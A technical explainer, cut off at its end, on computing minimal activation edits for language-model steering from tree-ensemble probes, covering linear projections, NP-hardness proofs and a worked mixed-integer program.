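# Computing activation edits from tree ensembles and other non-differentiable classifiers

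## What an activation edit is, and why tree ensembles give no gradient

An activation edit changes a neural network's internal numbers while the network runs. Researchers use these edits to learn which of those numbers the network depends on, and to change its behaviour without retraining it. One way to compute an edit is to train a classifier to recognise a concept from the internal numbers, then find the smallest change to them that would reverse the classifier's prediction. For a linear classifier, this takes one line of algebra. A tree ensemble, which sums or averages the outputs of many decision trees, requires a search because it provides no gradient to follow.

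A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. Edits usually change the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, and from which the model computes its prediction of the next token. This vector has 1,600 coordinates in GPT-2-XL (2019) and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B (2023).

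Steering means editing a network's activations to change its behaviour in an intended way. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activation from the "Love" activation, and added the result to the residual stream while the model continued some other text. The model then continued a sentence that opened with hatred as a declaration of love. With a vector for weddings, added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it. A common variant replaces the single pair of prompts with many examples and uses the difference-of-means vector, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

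Neither recipe needs a classifier. The other route uses a probe, a classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. The Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on auxiliary models gives the standard procedure, which is to run the model on labelled text, save the activations, fit a classifier to them without changing the model's weights, and test the classifier on examples it has not seen.

### The edit a linear probe supplies

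A linear probe assigns an activation x the score w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant, and the sign of the score is the label. An edit r changes the score by w·r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that change can be at most ‖w‖ times ‖r‖ in size, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length, and it reaches this maximum only when r lies along w. So the shortest edit that brings the score to zero is

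r = −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖²

and its length is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Geometrically, the edit drops a perpendicular from x onto the flat boundary between the two labels. Take a probe on two coordinates u and v with score 3u + 4v − 10. At (0, 0) the score is −10, and the formula gives the edit (1.2, 1.6), of length 2. This lands exactly on the boundary, so a label flip needs a little more. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, a method for image classifiers, lengthen the final edit by 2% to get across.

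Work on language models uses the same projection in different notation. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) fits a linear probe at each layer it controls and passes the probe's score through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that converts a score into a probability. If the probability of, say, toxic text exceeds a chosen limit p, *LiSeCo* applies the shortest edit that brings it down to p. This is the same projection with a target score of ln(p/(1−p)) instead of zero. Otherwise, it leaves the activation unchanged. *LiSeCo* applies this method to the residual streams of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B, with negligible extra computation. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "probe-then-steer" for the wider practice of taking an edit's direction from the probe's weights and then setting its strength from the probe's score. The calibration rule it adopts is also this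 projection.

A linear probe therefore always edits in the same direction, and only the length varies between activations. Nonlinear probes can be more accurate, but, as Gao and colleagues point out, they do not naturally yield one reusable vector. A differentiable nonlinear probe does have a gradient, the vector of slopes of its score along each coordinate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this gradient as a local substitute for w. They approximate the classifier by a linear one at the current point, take the projection step, and repeat from the new point until the label changes. This greedy procedure isn't guaranteed to find the smallest edit, but they found its edits small enough to be good approximations. It requires a nonzero gradient at each point where it takes a step.

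### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree classifies by a series of threshold tests, each on a single coordinate: is coordinate 17 at most 0.4? One answer leads left and the other right, and the path ends at a leaf, which holds a number. (Some trees test weighted combinations of coordinates instead. Ensembles seldom use these "oblique" trees.)

A random forest trains many trees on randomly varied versions of the data, considers a random subset of coordinates at each split, and combines the trees' outputs. *Ensemble methods*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, explains that this randomness reduces overfitting. Single trees vary a lot with their training data, and if their errors are partly independent, averaging cancels some of them. scikit-learn averages the trees' probabilities, whereas the original method counted one vote per tree.

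Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to reduce the error that the existing ones leave. Chen and Guestrin's *XGBoost* (2016), which introduced one of the standard implementations, defines the model as a sum of K regression trees with a numerical score on every leaf. Its training objective also penalizes large leaf scores, and *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* (2026) identifies this explicit penalty as what separates XGBoost from earlier boosting methods and from random forests. The "gradient" in gradient boosting is the slope of the training error with respect to the model's predictions. It is used to grow the trees and doesn't measure how the score changes when the input does.

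These differences decide which trees come out of training. Once training is over, an edit has to deal with the same object in every case:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

where f_t(x) is the number on the leaf that x reaches in tree t, and the label is the sign of F. A boosted classifier has this form already. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* describes its output as a base value plus one contribution per tree, passed through a function that turns the total into a probability, and for two classes a probability of one half corresponds to a total of zero. A forest that averages probabilities takes the same form after subtracting one half from every leaf.

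Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a region of the input space. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes this region by walking down from the root. The root's region is the whole space, and each test along the path cuts the allowed interval of one coordinate at the threshold, with values equal to the threshold going left. The region that remains at the leaf is called the leaf box. Its sides are parallel to the axes, and it may be unbounded in some directions. The tree outputs the same number for every input in the box.

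An input reaches one leaf in each of the K trees, and Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, call this list of leaves a leaf tuple. The tuple is valid if some input reaches all its leaves, which means that the K leaf boxes overlap. Their overlap is also a box, and F is constant on it, so F is a step function. Its gradient is zero inside each box and undefined at thresholds where F jumps. Using this zero gradient in the projection step means dividing by zero. Adding trees does not help, because it creates more and often smaller steps that are still flat.

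Listing all the regions of a realistic ensemble is also impractical. An ensemble of K trees with N leaves each has N^K leaf tuples, or more than 10¹⁸⁰ for 200 trees of eight leaves. Many of these tuples are invalid, but *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) notes that the number of constant regions still grows exponentially with the size of the forest, and that real forests can have hundreds or thousands of trees.

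### The minimal edit and four ways to measure it

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, state the problem in a form that fits any classifier c and any distance d. Given x, find the x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x).

The change x′ − x is the minimal edit. Researchers call x′ an adversarial or evading example when they study classifier robustness, and a counterfactual explanation when they study how to explain decisions. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant how much more income would have gotten the loan approved. The mathematics is the same in both fields, and nearly all the algorithms come from one or the other.

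The smallest edit depends on how distance is measured. The table lists the four distances that Kantchelian and colleagues treat, with the smallest edit under each for the linear probe 3u + 4v − 10, starting from (0, 0).

| Distance | Definition | Edit it favours | Smallest edit for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of coordinates changed | as few coordinates as possible, by any amount | one coordinate, such as v by 2.5 or u by 3.33 |
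| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | few coordinates, with a small total change | (0, 2.5) |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | small changes spread over more coordinates | (1.2, 1.6) |
| L-infinity | largest absolute change | an even spread, with the largest change kept low | (1.43, 1.43) |

None of these distances accounts for how much activations normally vary, which differs greatly between directions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports that in layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, the variance was 25,570 along the direction in which activations vary most, but 3.83 along a direction that influenced the model's answers about birth years. A step of length 10 is about 0.06 standard deviations along the first direction and about five along the second. A short edit can therefore move activations off-manifold, meaning outside the set that the network produces on real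 inputs.

An edit computed from a tree ensemble never needs to change a coordinate that no tree tests, whereas the L2 edit from a linear probe changes every coordinate with a nonzero weight. A value equal to a tree's threshold goes left, so if an edit has to push a coordinate above a threshold of 1, there is no smallest value that works. In practice, one adds a small margin to the threshold, and "the minimal edit" means the limit as that margin shrinks to zero.

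### A toy ensemble of three trees

Let an activation have just two coordinates, u and v, and let three trees score it. Tree A gives −1 if u is at most 1, and +1 otherwise. Tree B gives −1 if v is at most 1.8, and +1 otherwise. Tree C first tests whether u exceeds 3 and gives +1 if it does; if not, it gives −1 when v is at most 1 and +1 when v exceeds 1. The label is the sign of the sum. There are seven leaves, with these boxes:

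| Leaf | Range of u | Range of v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | u ≤ 1 | any | −1 |
| A2 | u > 1 | any | +1 |
| B1 | any | v ≤ 1.8 | −1 |
| B2 | any | v > 1.8 | +1 |
| C1 | u ≤ 3 | v ≤ 1 | −1 |
| C2 | u ≤ 3 | v > 1 | +1 |
| C3 | u > 3 | any | +1 |

The starting activation (0, 0) reaches A1, B1 and C1, so its score is −3 and its label is negative. Those three boxes overlap where u and v are both at most 1, and any edit that stays in that region leaves the score at −3. Changing u or v by 0.01 therefore doesn't show which direction would raise the score.

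Choosing one leaf from each tree gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 leaf tuples, but four are invalid. A1 cannot go with C3, since u would have to be both at most 1 and above 3. B2 cannot go with C1, since v would have to be both above 1.8 and at most 1. Each conflict rules out two tuples, so the plane divides into eight regions of constant score.

For a single tree, the minimal edit is easy to compute. The shortest move into a leaf's box leaves every coordinate already in range unchanged and moves each of the others to the nearest edge, so we can measure the distance to every leaf with the desired label and take the closest. Chen and colleagues show that this takes time proportional to the size of the tree. For tree C alone, the minimal edit from (0, 0) raises v just past 1. In the ensemble, the same edit raises the score only from −3 to −1, because the outputs of trees A and B do not change, and the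 label stays negative. Flipping the label requires a combination of leaves whose boxes overlap and whose scores add up to more than zero. Finding one is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Finding an edit and changing the network

A minimal edit flips the classifier's label by construction, and we can verify the flip without running the rest of the network. Whether the edit also changes the network's behaviour depends on what the later layers do with the changed coordinates. We call an edit classifier-specific if it flips the classifier it came from but does not change the network's behaviour as intended.

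Even a linear probe can decode accurately and still produce edits that have little effect. Emneby and colleagues worked with a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, where the correct prediction for any belief about those states is known exactly. They fitted one probe by ordinary least squares and another by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, and chose the penalty that made interventions work best. They then applied the smallest L2 edit that changed each probe's output to a chosen belief. The least-squares probe decoded beliefs with about a fortieth of the ridge probe's squared error, but its edits barely changed the network's predictions. Measured against the correct predictions, the error after these edits was about 110 times the error after the ridge edits. The least-squares probe also decoded better on held-out data, so testing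 decoding there would not have revealed the problem.

On Llama-2-7B, the same authors replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with that of a person born in another decade. Editing along the least-squares direction left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no edit, while editing along the ridge direction roughly halved it to 7.1. They attribute this to how least squares sets its weights. It divides a direction's covariance with the target by the direction's variance, so a direction in which activations hardly vary can get a huge weight from a weak correlation, whether or not the network uses it.

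That formula does not apply to trees. A tree's threshold test depends on the order of the values, not their scale, so no weight becomes very large. But it also means that a tree can split on a nearly constant coordinate as readily as on any other, provided it separates the training examples well. Fitting does not check whether later layers use that coordinate, so trees probably still have the problem to some degree.

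Even when an edit comes with a proof, the proof covers only the activation. Cheng and Amo Alonso guarantee that the edited activation falls in the region their probe allows. They can guarantee the effect on the generated text only under rigid assumptions, so they test it by experiment. They also suggest that how closely the text follows the edited activation indicates whether the concept, as the probe represents it, plays a causal part in generation. A classifier-specific edit fails as steering, but it is evidence that the probe found something the network does not rely on at that point.

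No published study appears to have carried out every step on a language model: training the tree ensemble on activations, computing a minimal edit, writing it back and measuring the output. Research on tree ensembles provides evidence on whether the edit can be found, mostly for images and tabular data, while steering research tests whether an edit changes the network's behavior, mostly with linear directions.

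## What tree ensembles learn from activations

A linear probe gives each coordinate one fixed weight, so raising coordinate 17 by a given amount has the same effect on the score regardless of the other coordinates. A tree can make that effect depend on whether coordinate 17 is above a threshold and whether coordinate 40 is low. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two coordinates is high, and the four combinations of high and low are equally common. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four correctly, while a tree with two levels of tests can classify all four. Training may still miss such a pattern because neither coordinate is informative alone, so splitting on either one first doesn't improve the predictions. Trees also train quickly, and the default settings of the main libraries often work well enough.

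Whether the flexibility of tree ensembles helps depends on how networks store concepts. If most concepts lie along a direction in activation space, a linear probe already has the right kind of boundary, while a tree ensemble has to approximate that boundary with many small steps.

### Accuracy against simpler probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where they wanted strong baselines for a different kind of probe. They collected 113 binary classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they ran Gemma-2-9B on the texts and saved the activation at the last token. They fitted five kinds of baseline probe to the raw activations: logistic regression (a linear probe), logistic regression on principal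 components (the directions in which activations vary most), nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training examples), XGBoost, and small neural networks with one to three hidden layers.

The authors tried ten settings for each method on each task and kept the one that did best on validation data. For XGBoost, they drew the settings at random from a grid of 50 to 250 trees, two to five levels deep. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

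With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the baselines did best on layer 20, where logistic regression most often had the highest test AUC, though trees may have done better on some tasks. The paper compares the methods in a chart and gives no table of XGBoost's scores, so it is better evidence of how the methods rank than of how far apart they are.

The linear probe, a logistic regression, left almost no room for improvement on many tasks, scoring 0.999 at recognising spam and 0.995 at recognising basketball players. There was much more room for improvement on other tasks, including answering true-or-false questions about common sense (0.695) and identifying medical texts on digestive diseases (0.618).

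The set-up is also hard for trees because Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 coordinates, more than three times the number of training examples. With that many candidates for each split, some will separate the training examples by luck. Penalised logistic regression can instead combine weak evidence from all the coordinates at once. This difference probably explains part of the result, although the comparison does not isolate its effect.

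### SteerBoost

The case for using trees is stronger when the activations have already been reduced to a modest number of meaningful measurements. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with SteerBoost, which predicts from the first few generated tokens whether a steering attempt will work.

To train it, they steered three small language models (1.7 to 3 billion parameters) towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to answering like a lawyer, on the same 50 prompts. They added either a difference-of-means vector, at 45 strengths, or a vector taken from a linear probe's weights, at 18 strengths, which produced about 1.4 million generations in total. GPT-5-nano labelled each one as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the response no longer answers the prompt coherently). Across all strengths, only 11% to 23% of attempts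 succeeded, depending on the model and the kind of vector, so most of the text generated in a trial-and-error search for a good strength is wasted.

SteerBoost generates up to six tokens with the steering vector added, then runs the model on the same tokens without it. Because the tokens are identical, any difference in activations comes from the edit. At four token positions and seven layers, SteerBoost measures how long this difference is, how closely it aligns with the steering vector, how much of the original direction remains, and how these quantities change from token to token. XGBoost predicts the label from these measurements and the steering vector's length and strength.

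Fan and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, which counts a rare label as much as a common one. Each label's F1 score combines the share of predictions of that label that are right with the share of its true cases found. On 30 concepts absent from training, SteerBoost scored 0.69 to 0.72 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.65 to 0.69 for probe vectors. On new prompts for familiar concepts, it scored about 0.80 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.68 to 0.74 for probe vectors. It identified over-steering most reliably, finding 87% to 93% of cases. Its most common mistake was classifying successes as under-steering, which it did for 20% to 37% of successes.

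These predictions are accurate enough to help choose a strength. For each prompt and concept, SteerBoost ranks all the strengths by predicted probability of success. The language model then writes full responses for the top candidates in order, stopping at the first success. With up to 20 candidates, this reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. SteerBoost doesn't need to invert the trees, because the direction of the edit is fixed in advance and the search only compares a list of strengths.

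In the same paper, Fan and colleagues compared the trees with linear probes. They trained a separate logistic regression for each of the 28 combinations of token and layer, using a single raw steered activation as input. The best probe, chosen in hindsight, was competitive with the trees on familiar concepts and better at predicting the outcome for probe vectors. On new concepts, its score fell by roughly 9 to 13 points out of 100, and the trees did better in five of six combinations of model and vector. However, the trees received comparisons between steered and unsteered activations at many positions, while the probe received only one activation, so the better generalisation may be due more to those measurements than to the trees.

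A threshold on one of SteerBoost's inputs has an obvious meaning, such as "the change points mostly along the steering vector", whereas a threshold on a single coordinate of a raw activation may not mean anything.

### Why rotating the activations changes the trees

Applying the same rotation R to every activation x preserves all lengths and angles, and the activations hold the same information. A linear probe can make the same predictions after the rotation if its weights w are rotated too, because (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. Rotating w does not change its length, so training with a penalty on squared length still leads to the same predictions. But a tree's test on a single coordinate becomes a test on a weighted sum of coordinates, which an ordinary split cannot express.

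As a two-dimensional example of this drawback, suppose activations are spread evenly over the square where u and v both run from 0 to 1, and the concept is present when u + v exceeds 1. The boundary is a diagonal line. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new coordinate is (u + v)/√2, and a single threshold on it separates the two classes perfectly.

In the original coordinates, a tree can only approximate the diagonal with horizontal and vertical pieces. For example, it can form a staircase by cutting the square into n vertical strips of equal width and, in each strip, thresholding v at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. Each strip then misclassifies two small triangles whose short sides are 1/(2n), with a combined area of 1/(4n²), so the staircase misclassifies 1/(4n) of the square.

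| Strips | Threshold tests | Share of activations misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 9 | 5% |
| 25 | 49 | 1% |

An ensemble can produce the same staircase with 49 one-test trees, 24 on u and 25 on v. Each tree adds 1 to the score when its coordinate exceeds its threshold, and the label is positive when the score reaches 25. A single tree has to repeat its tests on v inside every strip, so its number of tests multiplies with each added coordinate, while the ensemble's grows in proportion to the number of coordinates.

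Even a sum of trees needs many tests to approximate a direction that spreads its weight over thousands of coordinates. The largest ensemble in Kantamneni and colleagues' grid, with 250 trees of five levels, contains at most 7,750 tests, or about two for each coordinate of Gemma-2-9B's activations.

The staircase also distorts the minimal edit. With two strips, the tree predicts a positive label if v exceeds 0.75 in the left half of the square or 0.25 in the right half. From (0.2, 0.2), the shortest L2 edit that reaches the true diagonal is (0.3, 0.3). The shortest edit that flips the tree's label is (0.3, 0.05), which ends at the corner of the staircase at (0.5, 0.25). There u + v is only 0.75, well short of the concept's boundary at u + v = 1. Every staircase of this kind has corners on the negative side of the diagonal, and a search for the smallest edit tends to find them. More strips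 bring the corners closer to the diagonal. Fitting the trees in suitable coordinates and mapping the edit back can remove the corners, if we know which coordinates to use.

### Whether single coordinates mean anything

There is little reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful. Layers read from and write to the stream through matrices, so we could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to compensate, and get the same outputs, apart from some details of how the model normalises its activations. Kantamneni and colleagues also think activations are unlikely to have privileged coordinates. They tried summarising a text by the maximum of each coordinate over all its tokens, which depends on the choice of axes just as a tree does, and it worked poorly.

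MLP neurons are more promising. Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, a small network that takes input from the residual stream, computes a set of hidden values called neurons, and adds its output back to the stream. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the network computes. Each neuron's axis therefore matters to the computation, but it may not correspond to a concept a person would recognise.

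For some years, most interpretability researchers thought that individual neurons were not natural units for human understanding. Anthropic (2023) argued that this is because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, principal components explained the activations better than neurons did and were easier to interpret.

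Several studies from 2026 take a more favourable view of neurons in modern language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparently mixed neurons developed from a single idea. One of them first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on the chosen cut-offs. Since the two poles can have different functions, a tree would need a separate threshold for each.

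Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still contribute the same thing each time. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model has to name the password cracker John the Ripper and when it has to name a Gospel's author. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these mostly represent concepts related to the fact. So even if every neuron were perfectly interpretable, an edit that changes as few of them as possible could easily be too small to change the model's behaviour.

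Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A tree can isolate such a range with a threshold test, whereas a linear model applies the same weight to weak and strong activations. But only about 30 of 1,024 randomly chosen examples would lie above the 97th percentile, so learning the threshold requires either a lot of data or examples chosen to contain the concept.

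It is less clear how many neurons a tree ensemble would need as inputs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. On each pass, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying, and the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%.

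inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, held the loss to the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and counted the neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token grew from about 14,000 to 286,000. Spread over the largest model's 62 layers, that is around 4,600 neurons in each. These are the neurons needed for everything the model is doing at that token, and a single concept may involve far fewer. Cammarata's 90% estimate is a separate claim, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested.

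Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons as classifiers more directly. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they write, without training on labelled examples. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but they steered the models about as well as trained methods. How well a neuron detects a concept therefore doesn't always predict how well it can control that concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also warns that networks may process a direction in complicated ways even when linear probes read it well.

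The remaining option is to learn new coordinates. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a much longer vector of features, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. A tree split can naturally test whether a feature is active. Kantamneni and colleagues trained only logistic regression on these features, so their results are only indirect evidence about trees, but they are not encouraging. When they added these probes to the five baselines and used validation data to pick the best method for each task, average test performance fell slightly. In a variant that pooled features over all the tokens of a text, the probes got worse when each feature's value was replaced with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, as a single tree test does.

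Individual features can still be very accurate on the data used to choose them. One that responds to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 for detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French. Another separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. A tree that split on this feature would classify fairly well, but the minimal edit computed from it would probably change how the model represents punctuation.

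## Exact minimal edits by integer and constraint programming

A minimal edit moves an activation to the nearest region where the leaf scores add up to the other label. An exact method finds that region and proves that no closer one exists. Exact methods usually encode the choice of leaves as equations or logical rules and pass these to a general-purpose solver.

### Why no method is fast on every ensemble

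Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether an ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete, even when the input's distance from the original doesn't matter. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, in this case by running the ensemble on the proposed input. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

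The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into trees. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. Kantchelian and colleagues use one coordinate per variable and one tree per clause. A variable counts as true when its coordinate exceeds 0.5.

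Suppose a formula has ten clauses, and one of them is "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". It fails in a single case, when x₁ and x₂ are false and x₃ is true. Its tree works as follows:

1. If x₁ exceeds 0.5, output +1. Otherwise go on.
2. If x₂ exceeds 0.5, output +1. Otherwise go on.
3. If x₃ is at most 0.5, output +1. Otherwise output −10.

An assignment that satisfies all ten clauses scores +10. If any clause fails, the total is at most 9 − 10 = −1. A positive input exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast way to find positive inputs would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The hardness comes from the coordinates the trees share rather than from their depth, since each tree has only three tests.

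Finding even a nearly minimal edit is hard in the worst case. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) studied an objective that adds the prediction error to the weighted size of the edit. For tree ensembles with binary inputs, they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, unless P = NP. They describe continuous inputs as largely unexplored.

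A small addition to the 3-SAT trees gives a similar result for minimal edits with continuous coordinates. We add a test at the top of every tree that outputs +1 whenever an extra coordinate z exceeds some huge threshold. There is now an obvious positive input, but it is very far away. An algorithm that always found an edit at most 100 times longer than necessary under L1, L2 or L-infinity would have to find a nearby positive input whenever one existed, so it would solve 3-SAT. This version is also closer to the situation with a probe, where the training activations that contain the concept always give us some positive inputs.

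These are all worst-case results, and in practice probes are not trained on encoded logic problems. Kantchelian and colleagues note that minimal edits may be easy to compute for the ensembles that ordinary training produces, and they wrote an exact algorithm to find them.

### A mixed-integer linear program

Their algorithm is a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of variables, some of which must be whole numbers, subject to linear equations and inequalities. The toy ensemble of three trees is small enough to write out in full.

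Each distinct threshold in the ensemble gets a binary variable, which equals 1 when the edited coordinate is at or below the threshold. Trees that repeat a test share the variable. The toy needs four: p₁ for u ≤ 1, p₂ for u ≤ 3, q₁ for v ≤ 1 and q₂ for v ≤ 1.8. Anything at most 1 is also at most 3, so the variables for each coordinate follow the order of its thresholds:

p₁ ≤ p₂ and q₁ ≤ q₂.

A coordinate with K thresholds needs K − 1 of these inequalities, which leave K + 1 possible settings, one for each interval the thresholds create.

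Each leaf also gets a variable between 0 and 1, which should equal 1 if the edited activation reaches that leaf. The leaf variables of a tree sum to one:

A1 + A2 = 1, B1 + B2 = 1, C1 + C2 + C3 = 1.

Further constraints link leaves to thresholds. The test at a tree's root holds exactly when the active leaf lies on that side of the root, which gives

A1 = p₁, B1 = q₂, C1 + C2 = p₂.

Tests lower down matter only if the path gets that far. Tree C looks at v only when u is at most 3, so the constraint for its second test is looser:

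C1 ≤ q₁ ≤ 1 − C2.

q₁ must be 1 if C1 is active and 0 if C2 is active, and it can be either if C3 is active. Once the threshold variables are integers, the constraints force exactly one leaf variable per tree to 1 and the others to 0. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore leave the leaf variables continuous, which gives the solver fewer variables to branch on.

The flipped label is one more inequality, in which each leaf variable carries its leaf's score:

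−A1 + A2 − B1 + B2 − C1 + C2 + C3 ≥ 1.

In general the right-hand side is zero. Three outputs of ±1 always sum to an odd number, so here 1 is the smallest total that counts as positive.

The distance can also be written as a linear expression. The closest point of an interval is either the starting value itself or the interval's nearer edge, so each coordinate can contribute only K + 1 different amounts. From u = 0, staying at or below 1 contributes 0, moving just past 1 contributes 1, and moving just past 3 contributes 3. The expression (1 − p₁) + 2(1 − p₂) gives these values. Squaring the amounts only changes the weights, so squared L2 distance is linear too.

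| Distance | What the program minimises, starting from (0, 0) |
|---|---|
| L0 | (1 − p₁) + (1 − q₁) |
| L1 | (1 − p₁) + 2(1 − p₂) + (1 − q₁) + 0.8(1 − q₂) |
| L2, squared | (1 − p₁) + 8(1 − p₂) + (1 − q₁) + 2.24(1 − q₂) |
| L-infinity | b, with b ≥ (1 − p₁) + 2(1 − p₂) and b ≥ (1 − q₁) + 0.8(1 − q₂) |

L-infinity measures the largest change in any coordinate, not a sum over coordinates, so it needs the extra variable b, which must be at least as large as the change in each coordinate.

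### Solving the toy ensemble

The order constraints allow nine settings of the threshold variables. Two of them reach the same three leaves, so the nine settings describe the eight regions of constant score, five of which have a positive label. The table gives the nearest point in each positive region, ignoring the tiny margin needed to cross a threshold.

| Region | Score | Nearest point | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
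|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 1, v > 1.8 | +1 | (0, 1.8) | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 < u ≤ 3, 1 < v ≤ 1.8 | +1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 1 < u ≤ 3, v > 1.8 | +3 | (1, 1.8) | 2 | 2.8 | 2.06 | 1.8 |
| u > 3, v ≤ 1.8 | +1 | (3, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| u > 3, v > 1.8 | +3 | (3, 1.8) | 2 | 4.8 | 3.50 | 3 |

Under L0, raising v past 1.8 and raising u past 3 are tied, since each changes one coordinate. Under L1, the minimal edit is to raise v alone, at distance 1.8. Under L2, it moves both coordinates just past 1, at distance √2, and under L-infinity it reaches the same point, at distance 1. Whether u changes at all therefore depends on the choice of distance, which matters if we want to use the edit as evidence about which coordinates represent the concept.

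All of these edits stop at a score of +1, with one tree still negative. For a larger margin, the right-hand side of the label constraint can be raised from 1 to 3, which makes all three trees positive. The point (1, 1.8) is then optimal under every distance, and the L1 distance rises from 1.8 to 2.8.

A solver can't list all the regions of a realistic ensemble, so it uses branch and bound. It first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program that is quick to solve and whose optimum can't exceed the true one. In the L1 problem with 0 on the right of the label constraint, as in the general form, the relaxed optimum sets q₁ and q₂ to 0.25 and has an objective value of 1.35. These fractional values don't correspond to a real edit, so the solver tries both values of q₂. With q₂ = 0, it gets a whole-number solution with an objective value of 1.8, which is a real edit. With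 q₂ = 1, the relaxed objective value is 1.5, but further splits on p₁ and q₁ leave only cases that are impossible or have an objective value of at least 2. The solver discards these cases, which proves that 1.8 is optimal.

Setting the right-hand side to 1 excludes no valid edit, and the first relaxation then gives the answer 1.8 with every integer variable at a whole number, so the solver doesn't need to branch. Two programs with identical solutions can therefore take very different amounts of work to solve, and much of the later research looks for better ways to write the same problem.

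Kantchelian and colleagues solved their integer program with Gurobi, a commercial solver, for classifiers that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s in 784-pixel images. They computed optimal edits on 100 images for a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 and for a random forest of 80 trees up to 22 levels deep. They also trained an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 6 on millions of altered images to make its label harder to flip. For that ensemble, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine.

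### OCEAN: fewer binary variables

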